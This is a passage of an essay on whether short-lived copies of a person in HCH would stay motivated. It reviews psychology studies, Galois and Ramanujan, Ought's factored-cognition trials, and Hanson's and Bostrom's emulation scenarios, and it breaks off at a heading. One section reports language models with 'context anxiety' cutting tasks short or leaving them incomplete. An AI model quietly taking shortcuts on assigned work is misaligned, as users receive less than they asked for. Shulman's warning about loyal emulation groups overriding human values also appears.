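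That second finding would be encouraging for HCH, because a copy with no future to develop itself for can still help whoever asked the question. But the evidence is thin, and a related study of 385 health care workers and 1,169 university employees found no link between time perspective and generativity. The finding may also not carry over to HCH, because passing on experience to a younger colleague is more personal than sending a proof to another copy of oneself.

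Two other studies in the review are more discouraging. Among 234 women aged 40 to 45, those who saw their future as more open were more physically, emotionally and cognitively engaged in their work. In a 14-day survey of 67 Chinese clerical workers, those who saw their future as more open reported performing better at the task at hand.

The women were all within five years of one another in age, so the differences in their scores probably had more to do with outlook than with how many years they had left. A woman who likes her job and expects promotion will see possibilities ahead and also put more into her work, so this result is weak evidence that people with little time left work less hard. Even if time itself did matter, ordinary employees get part of the reward for today's effort later, in raises and reputation, while a copy gets none of its reward later, whether or not its goals change.

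### Age and curiosity

A copy asked to prove a lemma needs to want the answer, or at least be willing to look for it. If having less time left weakens people's interest in learning, older people should be less curious than younger people, and the difference should be smaller for older people who feel they have more time left.

Chu, Tsai and Fung proposed that people who see a limited future consider curiosity less important and become more selective about what they are curious about, and tested this with 857 European Americans, Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025) summarise several studies in which intellectual curiosity is lower at older ages, and suggest that a more limited future may be part of the reason. Jiang (2025) reports something similar in *The Relationship between Age and Lifelong Learning*,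 which combines two surveys and two experiments with 895 people in total. Older people did worse on measures of learning or reported less of it, but age made no reliable difference among people who saw a more expansive future.

These results support the theory, but the objection about optimism applies here too. A person of any age who expects a future full of possibilities will probably also enjoy new ideas.

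Whatley and colleagues suspected that researchers had been mixing up two kinds of curiosity. Trait curiosity is a person's general tendency to seek out knowledge, and state curiosity is the wish to know a particular thing at a particular moment. They measured both in 1,218 Americans aged 20 to 84, recruited online. For trait curiosity, people rated ten statements such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas." For state curiosity, they read 63 trivia questions that few people can answer, rated from 1 to 10 how curious they were about each answer, and then saw the answer for two seconds.

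Whatley and colleagues found that older people had lower trait curiosity (r = −.18) but higher state curiosity (r = .16). Age accounts for only about 3% of the variation in each. Their estimates, adjusted for education, income, gender and race, imply that a 70-year-old scores about 0.3 points lower than a 20-year-old on the four-point trait scale and about one point higher on the ten-point trivia scale. Middle-aged people may have been the least curious about the trivia, but the researchers hadn't planned to test for that.

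Swirsky (2024) lists several other studies in which older adults were also at least as curious as younger ones about specific things. *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr, 2026) reports a larger difference, with a correlation of .42 between age and curiosity about trivia among 80 younger and 80 older people. But the older people had about three more years of education than the younger ones and had volunteered in response to flyers and media postings, so they were probably more curious than most people their age.

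Whatley and colleagues think older people are more curious about particular questions because they know more, and a question is more interesting when it connects with something familiar. Their data fit this only partly, because older participants guessed fewer answers correctly than younger ones and were less confident in their guesses. The older participants may still have known more about the surrounding topics, but the researchers didn't measure that.

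Socioemotional selectivity theory can also explain the result. Someone who reads a trivia question benefits within seconds by learning the answer, while the benefits of a general love of learning come over years. If people with little time value knowledge less because its benefits are delayed, they should still be curious about things they can learn at once. This would be good news for HCH, because a copy might find out within its 15 minutes whether its lemma is true. However, people in the trivia task only had to wait for the answer, whereas a copy has to make the effort to work it out.

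Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr's results on trait curiosity come closer to that kind of persistence. They separated curiosity driven by the pleasure of learning from curiosity driven by the discomfort of not knowing. People with a lot of the second kind can't rest until they have solved a problem, and they work hard even on problems with no immediate relevance. On scales from 5 to 20, older people scored slightly higher on pleasure (16.1 against 15.2) but clearly lower on discomfort (10.0 against 12.7). People's own descriptions of curiosity fit this pattern. Hirsch, Virk and colleagues (2026) report in *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity* that younger people more often connected curiosity with feeling deprived, while older people more often mentioned its social side.

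If a short future caused this difference, a copy might enjoy an elegant lemma but give up more readily on one that is hard to prove. That cause is far from certain, because the two groups, with average ages of 20 and 71, differ in many ways besides how long they expect to live. For example, many 71-year-olds have learned from experience that they can live with an unanswered question.

Earlier researchers had found that older people look up less information before making a decision. In *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, Shavit and Carstensen (2020) asked 262 adults to choose among four activities in an imaginary scenario and let them view information about each one. But in this decision about how to spend time, older people wanted more information, particularly about what would be emotionally meaningful. Whatley and colleagues cite a search task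 in which younger people were more drawn to completely new topics and older people preferred to deepen what they already knew.

HCH mostly needs the second kind of interest. A copy of Hugh doesn't have to take up a new subject, since the designers would presumably give mathematical questions to someone who already knew mathematics. A shift from breadth to depth could even suit the work. But these studies compared people of different ages, and a copy would have Hugh's age and knowledge. If older people like depth because of knowledge they acquired over decades, shortening Hugh's future wouldn't give him more of that knowledge.

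### The size of the positivity effect

Carstensen's theory also predicts that people with little time left will pay more attention to pleasant things. The best estimate of the size of this effect in older people comes from Reed and colleagues, who combined 100 studies of attention and memory with 7,129 participants in total. Older adults favoured positive over negative material more than younger adults did, but the difference was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). About half of it came from older people leaning slightly towards the positive, and the rest from younger people leaning slightly towards the negative.

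The effect depended heavily on what participants had to do. In studies where they could look at pictures freely, it was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48). It fell to 0.13 in studies where researchers asked them to judge the material, warned them about a memory test or gave them a competing task. In those studies, older people considered separately no longer showed a reliable preference for positive material. A copy with a lemma to prove is much more like the participants in the second group of studies.

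Reed and colleagues also found larger effects in studies with a larger age gap between the groups, and they take this as a sign of gradual change over adult life. The data can't show much about that, because in nearly all the studies the older group was between 38 and 62 years older than the younger one. Those studies didn't compare, say, people of 30 with people of 50.

Age isn't the same as time left, and the positivity effect was absent in women with metastatic cancer. However, *Limited Time Horizons Lead to the Positivity Effect in Attention* (2024) found that limited horizons shifted attention towards the positive but didn't produce more positive emotions. This combination would make sense if a short future changed what people look for without necessarily making them feel better.

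Looking at happier pictures is also very different from leaving an unpleasant situation, which is the behaviour that would do most damage in HCH. *Characterizing Age-Related Positivity Effects* comes closer to measuring that behaviour. It pooled one laboratory's data on which emotional situations people choose to enter or avoid, and found no overall difference between younger and older adults.

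## Demanding mental work by people with little time left

For HCH, how hard people work on assigned tasks matters more than whether they look at cheerful pictures or choose a sister over a stranger, because proving a lemma takes effort and those choices take almost none. Psychologists have tested this mainly in older people, often to learn why they do worse than students on laboratory tests. The experiments seldom mention time horizons, but they help to show whether people with less time ahead hold back effort because thinking has become harder for them or because the task means little to them. Only the second reason could apply to a copy of a young man.

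### The cost of thinking hard

The psychologist Thomas Hess proposed the main account of how older people ration mental effort, called selective engagement. In *Selective Engagement of Cognitive Resources*, Hess (2014) assumes that older people have to try harder than younger people to reach a given level of performance, and are more tired afterwards. Czarnek, Kossowska and Richter explain in *Stereotyping and Effort Mobilization in Older Age* that, under this theory, people compare a task's benefits with the effort and fatigue it involves, and are likely to engage only if the benefits are large enough in proportion. Because tasks take more effort and cause more fatigue in older people, they are choosier, and their engagement depends more on how much a task matters to them.

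As an invented example, suppose people concentrate on a task when its benefit is at least twice the effort it takes. A dull memory test has a benefit of 12, and it takes 5 units of effort for a student but 8 for a retired teacher. The ratio is 2.4 for the student, who concentrates, and 1.5 for the teacher, who doesn't. If the test then turns out to matter to both of them and the benefit rises to 20, the ratios become 4 and 2.5, so the student concentrates as before and the teacher now does too.

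This calculation does not depend on how long a person has left to live. A copy of a young Hugh would have Hugh's brain, so its costs would also be 5, or lower if it won't exist long enough to be tired afterwards. On Hess's account, the copy would stop working only if its short future reduced the benefit it saw in the task, in this example to below 10.

Testing the account requires measuring effort, which is difficult because people may exaggerate how hard they tried, and a good score may come from talent. Researchers therefore often record the heart's response, particularly systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise with mental exertion. Czarnek and colleagues describe a study with five levels of difficulty in which older people made more effort than young people at the lower and middle levels but gave up sooner as the task got harder, as one would expect if thinking were more taxing for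 them.

*AGING, TASK DIFFICULTY, AND EFFORT* (Best, Freydefont and Freund, 2019) combined the available studies and at first found no age difference in effort across levels of difficulty. Their results varied a good deal, perhaps partly because they measured effort in different ways. So Hess may be right that effort is more taxing for older people, but the effect is less well established than single experiments suggest.

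### Making a task matter

Czarnek, Kossowska and Richter (2019), in *Aging, effort, and stereotyping*, tested whether older people try harder when a task involves them personally. They analysed data from 46 young adults and 45 older ones in Kraków. Everyone read short stories and then judged whether sentences had appeared in them. In an earlier version of this task, a story mentioned that an African American student took an exam, and one of the sentences shown afterwards said that he did badly. Someone who wrongly remembers reading that sentence has filled a gap with a stereotype, which takes less effort than keeping track of what the story said.

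About half the people in each age group read under conditions meant to make the task personally relevant. Older people in those conditions relied on stereotypes about as little as young people did, while the other older people relied on them more. The researchers also measured fast variation in the time between heartbeats, which usually falls when people exert themselves. This variation was lowest in the older people with the relevant task, which suggests they were working harder.

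The evidence for extra effort is weaker than the evidence for better answers. Systolic blood pressure showed no such effect, and the difference in heartbeats appeared only during the test, although the researchers had also expected it during reading. Of the 50 older people they recruited, 31 were taking medication for cardiovascular disease, which may have made both measures less reliable.

Other experiments made people accountable for their work. In a 2001 study by Hess, Rosenberg and Waters, which Czarnek and colleagues summarise, participants formed an impression of someone they had heard about. Older people were most accurate when the person was relevant to them, such as a pensioner looking for a retirement home, or when they expected to discuss their impression with another participant. Young people were about equally accurate in every condition. In a 2009 follow-up, participants judged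 whether candidates suited a job. Accountability led older people to rely more on deliberate recollection but did not affect the young. *They Cannot, They Will Not, or We Are Asking the Wrong Questions*, a review of research on how older people understand others, reports that some age differences disappear when people know they will have to justify their judgements.

According to *Motivation and social-cognitive abilities in older adults*, several other experiments also found that varying older people's motivation changed how well they did on tasks including memory and decision-making.

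A copy of Hugh would be accountable in one sense, because the copy above would read its proof and might find a mistake. But it would never have to explain the mistake to anyone, whereas the older people in these experiments expected to face another person. Part of their extra care may have come from not wanting to look foolish.

### The part a young person would share

The young participants worked equally well whether or not the task mattered to them. But the tasks were fairly easy for them, so the results don't show that a copy of a young man would work as well on a demanding task that didn't matter to him. According to motivational intensity theory, which Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self proposed in 1989, people make only as much effort as a task needs. The task's importance sets the most they are willing to do, so it makes a visible difference only when the task is demanding. Czarnek and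 colleagues used a moderately difficult task and predicted that involvement would not affect the young participants.

The results differ for harder tasks. In one experiment that Czarnek and colleagues describe, people who knew that others would evaluate their ability tried harder as the task got more difficult, but their effort dropped sharply at the hardest level, presumably because they thought success was impossible. People who expected no evaluation made little effort at any level. In another experiment, people worked hard on a difficult task that had implications for their identity, but not on an easy task or on a difficult one that had little to do with their identity.

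The theory adds that when people don't know how difficult a task is, their effort depends mainly on its importance. People usually don't know how hard a lemma is to prove until someone has proved it, so a copy's effort would depend mainly on how meaningful the work was to it, however young Hugh was. The copy might also give up if proving the lemma in 15 minutes looked hopeless, although handing on smaller lemmas would make success look more likely.

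Meaning also helped young people in the three studies in *Motivational influences on controlled processing* (Germain and Hess, 2007). People aged 17 to 26 and 58 to 86 read passages with distracting, irrelevant text mixed in. Both groups ignored the distractions better and understood more when the passage was relevant to their own age group. Ageing can't have made reading harder for a 20-year-old, so at least some of the benefit came from meaning alone.

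Relevance appears to help older people more, perhaps because mental work tires them more. Having less time left could also explain the extra benefit, if a short future makes people care more about whether an activity means something, as the walk experiment suggested. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking older readers to imagine the doctor's telephone call about a longer life. Their reading would be just as tiring as before, so relevance should help them as much as ever if tiredness explains the extra benefit, and less if time does.

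Caring about a task isn't always enough either. In a 2016 study by Stewart and colleagues, healthy older people made more effort as a task got harder, while people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, did not. Both groups rated success as similarly important, so the difference must lie in ability or in whether people thought they could succeed. A copy of a healthy Hugh would not have this impairment.

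Older people also respond to value in plainly artificial tasks. *Memory selectivity in younger* (2025) describes tests in which people earn points or money for remembering items of different value. Young people and healthy older people both remember the valuable items better. Young people usually remember more overall, but the gap often shrinks or disappears for high-value items. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people with less time ahead lose interest in any dull task a stranger sets them, because the two groups usually volunteer for different reasons. Students often want course credit, while older volunteers want to help science or find out whether their memory is still good, and may be embarrassed if it isn't.

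### Generativity

A copy's proof will be useful only to others, after the copy has ended. Generativity, the wish to benefit those who come after, might keep the copy working, though the surveys of employees disagreed on whether a limited future is associated with more generativity. Erik Erikson introduced the idea as a concern of middle age, but Korlat, Ristl and Nikitin (2024), in *Generativity across adulthood*, cite evidence that it begins in young adulthood and continues into old age. Like the wish to help whoever asked the question, generativity doesn't fit neatly into either of the theory's two classes of goals, although leaving something behind can feel very meaningful in the present.

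*Time Counts*, by Frieder Lang and Carstensen (2002), groups generativity with emotional goals. They asked 480 Germans aged 20 to 90 to sort cards showing which goals mattered most to them. People who saw their future as limited gave priority to generativity and managing their feelings, while those who saw it as open gave priority to knowledge and other practically useful goals. If the same were true of a copy, its short future might give it a stronger reason to finish the lemma.

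Sorting goals by priority shows their order, though, not how strongly a person wants each one. Suppose a woman's first goal is to learn Italian and her second is to help her grandson, and she then finds out she has a year to live. She may drop the Italian, which makes helping her grandson her top goal, without wanting to help him any more than before. Similarly, a copy whose other goals had become pointless might put its work first without being any keener to do it. That could be enough to keep it working if nothing else competed for its attention.

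Korlat and colleagues measured generativity by asking 115 adults in and around Vienna to rate statements such as "I am interested in the future development of mankind". These ratings measure how much people care rather than how they rank their goals. Generativity and time perspective were almost unrelated (r = .07). When the researchers adjusted for age, education and time spent near nature, people who saw a longer future were more generative (β = .34), the opposite of what Lang and Carstensen's result suggests. Older people were also more generative, despite their shorter futures.

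These results are hard to interpret because age and time perspective were strongly correlated (r = −.68). The statistical model in effect compares people of the same age who differ in how much future they think they have, and such people may differ mostly in optimism, as in the surveys of well-being. The study also used a convenience sample with an average age of only 38.

Korlat and colleagues mention two possibilities with very different consequences for HCH. Some researchers have found that people whose time is running out turn to goals that bring them no future benefit. Others have found that people may still want to help later generations but leave that wish off their list of goals when time gets very short. A copy with 15 minutes has less time than anyone in either line of research. If the second possibility is right, the copy might sincerely want the lemma proved and still spend its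 time on something else.

Most of this research measures what people care about, not what they do. In one exception, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) found that prompting people to think about their legacy increased their donations to an environmental charity. Donating is a real sacrifice, but it takes only a moment and doesn't require the sustained concentration that a proof does.

### Knowing who benefits

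Experiments on work have measured effort more directly. Grant and colleagues (2007), in *Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance*, studied a few dozen callers who raised money for a university. One group briefly met a student whose scholarship their work had helped fund. A month later, those callers were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money than before. Other callers read and discussed a letter from the same student but did not improve.

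The sample was small, and increases of that size probably overstate the effect in most workplaces. The letter had no detectable effect in Grant's experiment, which is more worrying for HCH, because a copy can't meet whoever asked the question and would know about that person only from text.

A much larger experiment, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2013), found that written information about a task's purpose can help. Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 online workers to label objects in medical images. They told some that they were marking tumour cells to assist researchers, told others nothing about the purpose, and told a third group that nobody would keep their work. Workers told they were helping researchers were more likely to take the job and labelled more images than those told nothing, but were no more accurate. Those told their work would not be kept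 labelled about as many images as those told nothing, but less accurately.

For HCH, accuracy matters more than quantity, because one bad proof can spoil the answers above it. The experiment suggests that a moving description of the beneficiary would do little to improve accuracy, while suspecting that nobody will use the answer could do real harm. The designers could avoid that harm by telling each copy truthfully what its answer is for. The beneficiary is another copy of Hugh, and so already about as familiar as possible.

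Even slight recognition can keep people going. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid students to find pairs of letters on sheets of random letters, offering less for each further sheet. The work was dull, and the pay rates were the same in all three groups. Students completed an average of 9.0 sheets when the experimenter looked over each one before filing it, 6.8 when the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, and 6.3 when the sheets went straight into a shredder.

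A copy gets no recognition of this kind, because it ends when it hands in its proof. It could only expect that someone will read the result. None of these workers and students thought they had little time left, so the experiments can't show whether knowing who benefits offsets the effect of an approaching end on motivation. They do suggest that people keep at dull work partly because they know who benefits, a reason that still applies when little time is left.

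### Galois and Ramanujan

A few people have done difficult mathematics when they had very little time left. Évariste Galois was 20 when he agreed to fight a duel on 30 May 1832. The night before, he wrote to his friend Auguste Chevalier, summarising his discoveries about which equations can be solved by radicals and his results on integrals. He asked Chevalier to ask the leading mathematicians Jacobi and Gauss how important the theorems were, and hoped that others would later find it worthwhile to sort out the mess. He was shot in the duel and died the next day.

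Galois is the closest historical match to a copy of Hugh. He was young and healthy, he expected to die, and he had hours left. He spent the night summarising and correcting his work. He had submitted a paper containing the main ideas of his theory to the French Academy of Sciences more than a year earlier, so the popular legend that he invented it that night is false. He noted beside one argument in the manuscript that the proof needed completing and that he didn't have the time. He also wrote farewell letters to political friends, so he did not give mathematics his whole attention.

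The note in the margin is encouraging because Galois reported the gap instead of hiding it. But it also shows that when time was short, he chose to pass on the outline of his life's work and leave one step of a proof unfinished, and one such step may be all that a copy has to do.

Srinivasa Ramanujan did new mathematical work in the last months of his life. He returned to India from England in 1919, seriously ill, and died in April 1920 at 32. In January 1920, he wrote to his collaborator G. H. Hardy about what he called mock theta functions, which behave much like theta functions in certain respects but are not theta functions themselves. He gave 17 examples but no complete definition, and mathematicians lacked a satisfactory general theory until Sander Zwegers supplied one in 2002. His widow said he kept working until a few days before he died.

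Ramanujan's work was purely exploratory, and he could not expect to benefit from it for long. It shows that a short future does not always end the pursuit of knowledge, though socioemotional selectivity theory does not claim that it does. Mathematics was probably also what he found most meaningful, in which case his work never conflicted with his priorities. He also had months to live and some hope of recovery, whereas a copy would have only minutes and no such hope.

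### The last works of 172 composers

In *The Swan-Song Phenomenon*, Dean Simonton (1989) analysed 1,919 works by 172 classical composers to test whether those written close to the composer's death differed from earlier ones. The last works tended to be shorter and to have less original melodies, but they were more popular and experts considered them more significant. These differences remained after he accounted for the composer's age, fame and total output, so they weren't just a result of growing old.

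If the composers sensed that death was near, they responded by doing less but doing it well. Their less original melodies also fit the idea that people turn towards familiar things before an ending. But Simonton measured how close a composer was to death, not whether the composer knew it, and some must have died unexpectedly. A work can also become popular because audiences are moved by the story that it was the composer's last.

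His data can't show how many composers stopped working when they realised they were dying. A composer who stopped at his diagnosis and spent his remaining year with his children would still have a last work, and a list of his compositions wouldn't show how he spent that year.

The same problem affects Galois and Ramanujan even more. People remember their last days because of the mathematics they did then. A mathematician who spent his last night with his brother instead would have left historians of mathematics nothing to discuss. We would have a few famous stories like these whether one dying mathematician in a thousand kept working or half of them did. The stories show that people can concentrate on abstract work very near the end, but we can't use them to estimate how common that is. For that, researchers would have to choose their mathematicians before knowing how each of them spent the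 time.

HCH's designers choose one person to copy, so most people don't have to be like Ramanujan. The designers would still have to find someone who would work this hard, with little time left, on a problem that wasn't his own. Galois and Ramanujan had chosen their subjects years before and loved them, and both were finishing or extending work that would carry their names. Hugh's copy, by contrast, is given lemma Aa because another copy found lemma A too hard.

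## Short-lived workers on assigned subquestions

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran trials to test factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks that each make sense on their own. Like Hugh's copies, the participants worked on small pieces of a problem that someone else had chosen.

### Ten minutes per person

In one set of trials in the autumn of 2018, programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require a short program. Each player worked for ten minutes and then left notes and code for the next, who had not seen the problem before. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

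The relays might have done better with more time. In its progress report from the end of that year, Ought (2018) counts 281 turns, an average of seven per problem, or 70 minutes. Fifteen of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns. A lone programmer with so little time would also have left many of the problems unsolved, even without spending any of it reading other people's notes.

Time doesn't explain every failure, though. In the longest relay, 41 players spent a total of almost seven hours on one problem. A mistake in a single line of code survived to the end, probably because nobody could understand the whole program and find the mistake within ten minutes. One player recalled needing an entire turn to read a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten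 minutes and didn't require understanding the full problem.

Ought attributed the failures to differences in skill, mistakes inherited from strangers, and players who tried to get as far as possible themselves instead of making things easier for the next person. Players usually needed several turns to learn to help the next person. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame. Neither account mentions players losing interest.

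But the trials were poorly suited to detecting a loss of interest. Nobody measured effort, and the average player took fewer than three turns, while a smaller group did much of the work. Anyone who got bored could stop playing, so those who continued were mostly people who liked it. A copy of Hugh can't leave its lemma to someone more interested, though it can pass parts of it to other copies of Hugh.

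More importantly, all of these people went on with their lives when their turn was over. The relay players were volunteers, and Ought paid the contractors it used in later trials. The ten-minute limit restricted how long they could work on a problem without shortening their future, so the trials don't test what socioemotional selectivity theory predicts about the copy. They do show that dividing work into short pieces causes serious problems even when nobody has a reason to despair. Bad answers from a tree of copies would therefore not necessarily mean that the copies lacked motivation.

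Some of these problems would be milder for Hugh. One player said the relay felt like collaborating with themselves across time, and Hugh's copies really would share habits and notation. Hugh could also practise before being copied, so every copy would start with the experience that relay players had to acquire. In relay, each worker continues the previous one's partial answer, which Ought calls iteration, whereas a copy in HCH need not read everything that came before.

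### Questions divided into a tree

Ought's Mosaic software was closer to HCH because it let people divide a question into subquestions and pass them on. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. The participants mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

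One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. The groups needed at least an hour or two, so they finished only a few. Ought thought they could have solved many more with extra time, but that the 90-second limit led to "frantic action" that made the problem harder than necessary. It therefore became more interested in limiting how much text people could read and write. The relay player who needed ten minutes to read a document also described feeling a lot of pressure. These are the only signs in the reports that a short time limit changed how people felt about the work, and they suggest that people felt rushed rather than indifferent. A copy with 15 minutes would have ten times as long as the Mosaic participants, which might remove most of the haste.

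In 2019, Ought turned from answering questions to judging answers. *What we do and why* (2019) describes trials in which a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album without reading more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge while the other was honest. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and a different judge then had to decide which of the two replies to each question was honest.

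Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without settling the original question. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good ways to divide questions as they played, but they mostly found tricks that suited this game's rules. Its own employees found the problem difficult too, and Ought concluded that a few people would need to concentrate on it for a long time. A copy couldn't do that in 15 minutes, so the designers would have to teach Hugh a good method before copying him.

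The last of these trials has the most detailed record of mistakes. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) had people judge short arguments about film reviews. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought analysed 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims, and treated a claim as false if any step looked weak. With the settings that worked best in hindsight, this method gave the right verdict on 34 of the 49. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

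The judges disagreed widely, and the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted. In eight, the judges failed to notice that some key evidence was missing, and also in eight, the individual steps were too complex. Some of the evidence was also hard to challenge because rebuttals could include only short quotations. The judges rejected 12 true claims, eight of them partly because of mistakes by the people who had built the arguments.

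Judges might overlook missing evidence because the task is hard or because they are bored. Ought proposed simpler steps, better instructions and more practice, which are remedies for judges who were already trying. It is reasonable to guess that they were, since many of the steps were subtle, but nobody can check this without a measure of effort. For example, Ought could have paid some judges a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus had made no difference, low effort would be a less likely explanation.

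Ought's general remedy for careless mistakes was to give the same piece of work to several people and have them vote. This would help HCH less, because five copies of one man working on the same lemma will probably make the same mistake.

### Context anxiety in language models

Some AI systems cut their work short when they seem to be running out of room for text. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or parts of words). An agent working on a long programming task gradually fills this window.

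In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, around Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to be treating its context window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Reminders to continue helped only if they appeared at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition got better results by giving the model access to a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. With this setup, the model behaved normally.

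Anthropic calls this tendency to finish early near a supposed limit "context anxiety". Sonnet 4.5 keeps track of its remaining tokens, and Anthropic's developer guide advises developers to tell the model if their software will save or compress its work, because otherwise it may try to wrap up. In Anthropic's own long programming projects, summarising the earlier conversation did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, so the engineers had to start a fresh agent with an empty context window and a set of handoff notes. The tendency was largely gone in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineers stopped restarting agents this way.

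Those fresh starts resemble Ought's relay, and here they helped. Each agent built one feature and left notes for a successor that knew only what the notes contained. So a short working life did not by itself make the agents hurry. They hurried when they had used most of their apparent allowance, and a new agent had used almost none. A copy of Hugh would be in a less comfortable position, because its allowance would be small from the start.

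Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Their largest version has 12 disks and takes 4,095 moves. They ran six models, most from 2025, and used a panel of other models to find cases in which a tested model complained that the task was too long for it. All the problems fitted within the models' real limits.

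The share of failures that involved such complaints ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. For Sonnet 4.5, the model that had caused Cognition trouble, it was 11%. The method counts only explicit complaints, so it would miss a model that takes shortcuts without saying so. Context anxiety was associated with about 15% lower accuracy after controlling for puzzle difficulty and differences between models.

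Igbinedion and colleagues think the models give up because they overestimate how much text a solution needs. Models that complained overestimated their token use by about 24%, and models that didn't complain underestimated it by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after they had finished, so a wrong estimate may have resulted from giving up, or been an excuse for it. The training experiment is more informative. Training a model on examples of reasoning that reached the right answer without such complaints cut context anxiety by more than half. It also improved accuracy more than training on all the correct examples did, which suggests that the model had learned a habit it could unlearn.

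Newer models behave differently but still often act too early. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to replace part of their working history with a summary. When told to wait until the context window was 85% full, most came close to doing so. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically first summarized when a 128,000-token window was only 29% full, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. With large windows, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about eight points lower than when the software managed their history. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no comparable loss.

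Devoto and colleagues also found that when a smaller window was nearly full and the software issued a warning, Opus 5.5 mostly handed in an answer, while the other three mostly summarised their history and kept working.

Training may explain much of this. Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs during training, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that this taught the model to economise even when it has plenty of space. They don't know how the other models learned their habits. A model that earns less reward for long answers will tend to give shorter ones whether or not it has anything like a feeling about running out of room, so the word "anxiety" describes the behaviour and is not evidence of a feeling.

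Nobody trained Hugh in this way, so we can learn little from the models about what he would want near his end. Their behavior also differs from what socioemotional selectivity theory predicts of people, who are supposed to turn to something more meaningful when they have little time. These models instead hand in the assigned work too soon. The one real similarity is that Sonnet 4.5 responded to how much room it appeared to have, just as people are supposed to respond to how much time they think they have. Models may have picked up some of our habits around deadlines from human writing, but that would still be evidence about haste, not about what Hugh would want.

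The findings matter more for the version of HCH that uses predicted answers. If developers penalised long answers, a model trained to predict Hugh could learn to stop early, even without any fear of ending. Every copy in the tree would then share a fault that Hugh never had, but developers can measure this fault and train against it.

### Hanson's spurs

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which most workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular people's brains. An em with a small job to do often makes a "spur", a copy that does the job in perhaps a few hours and then either ends or retires to run much more slowly and cheaply. A spur that ends is almost the same thing as a simulated copy of Hugh.

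Hanson expects ems to accept this, mainly because of selection. Copying is cheap, so employers would fill most jobs with copies of the few people who do them best, and he suggests that fewer than about a thousand originals might account for the great majority of ems. People who refused to make spurs, or whose spurs worked reluctantly, would lose work to people whose spurs worked willingly. After enough competition, nearly every em would descend from someone comfortable with the practice, even if most people alive today would hate it.

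This argument is strong if suitable people exist and the designers can identify them. Suppose that 1,000 people volunteer, and that copies of ten of them always work properly while copies of the other 990 lose interest half the time. If each volunteer must pass ten trials, all ten suitable people will pass, along with about one of the others by luck (990/1,024). The designers would then have a better than 90% chance of picking someone suitable. But the trials would have to use real copies that expected to end. Ten turns in Ought's relay would instead select people who like short puzzles. The designers would also need to recognise careless work, which is easy for a proof but hard for the kinds of questions that made people want HCH.

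Hanson's other reason is that an em may think of a spur's few hours as time it will forget, since the em that made the spur carries on with the same memories, friends and plans. He compares this to going to a party and remembering nothing of it the next day, perhaps because of a drug, which most people wouldn't call dying.

But no em would remember being a spur that ended. An em might have made a thousand spurs and remember only the convenience of having the work done. It would be calm about the arrangement only because it was the one that continued. Hanson's economy partly deals with this problem, because spurs that did bad work would cost the em money whatever it remembered. Hugh has no record of his copies' work when the designers first ask him, so his confidence that they won't mind would be only a prediction.

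### Saved states and loyal copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses similar workers in *Superintelligence* (2014). An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and eager, start a new copy from that state for each job and delete the copy afterwards. The employer would never pay for sleep or holidays, and the copies would have little time to get bored. Bostrom leaves open whether the most productive workers in such an economy would enjoy their lives.

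Bostrom's picture assumes that a good mood at the start lasts until the job is done. That is plausible for a 15-minute job if the copy thinks about little else. But the saved Hugh was cheerful before he was a copy, and on waking he would first learn that he is one. Saving him in a good state keeps tiredness from affecting his work on the lemma, but learning that he is a copy could still affect it.

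Carl Shulman goes further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), arguing that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could delete a copy once it finished its work, or restore a saved version before the copies' values drifted apart. A group whose members fought to survive would be slower and more expensive to run.

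Like Hanson, Shulman is describing who would win a competition, so his argument doesn't show that an ordinary person's copies would behave this way. The argument requires someone whose copies care more about a shared goal than about their own survival. Soldiers and parents sometimes put something above their own survival, but it is usually something they love. A copy of Hugh would need to care that much about a project to which it contributed only lemma Aa. Shulman also warns that a large group of perfectly loyal copies could become powerful enough to override human values.

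### "Lena"

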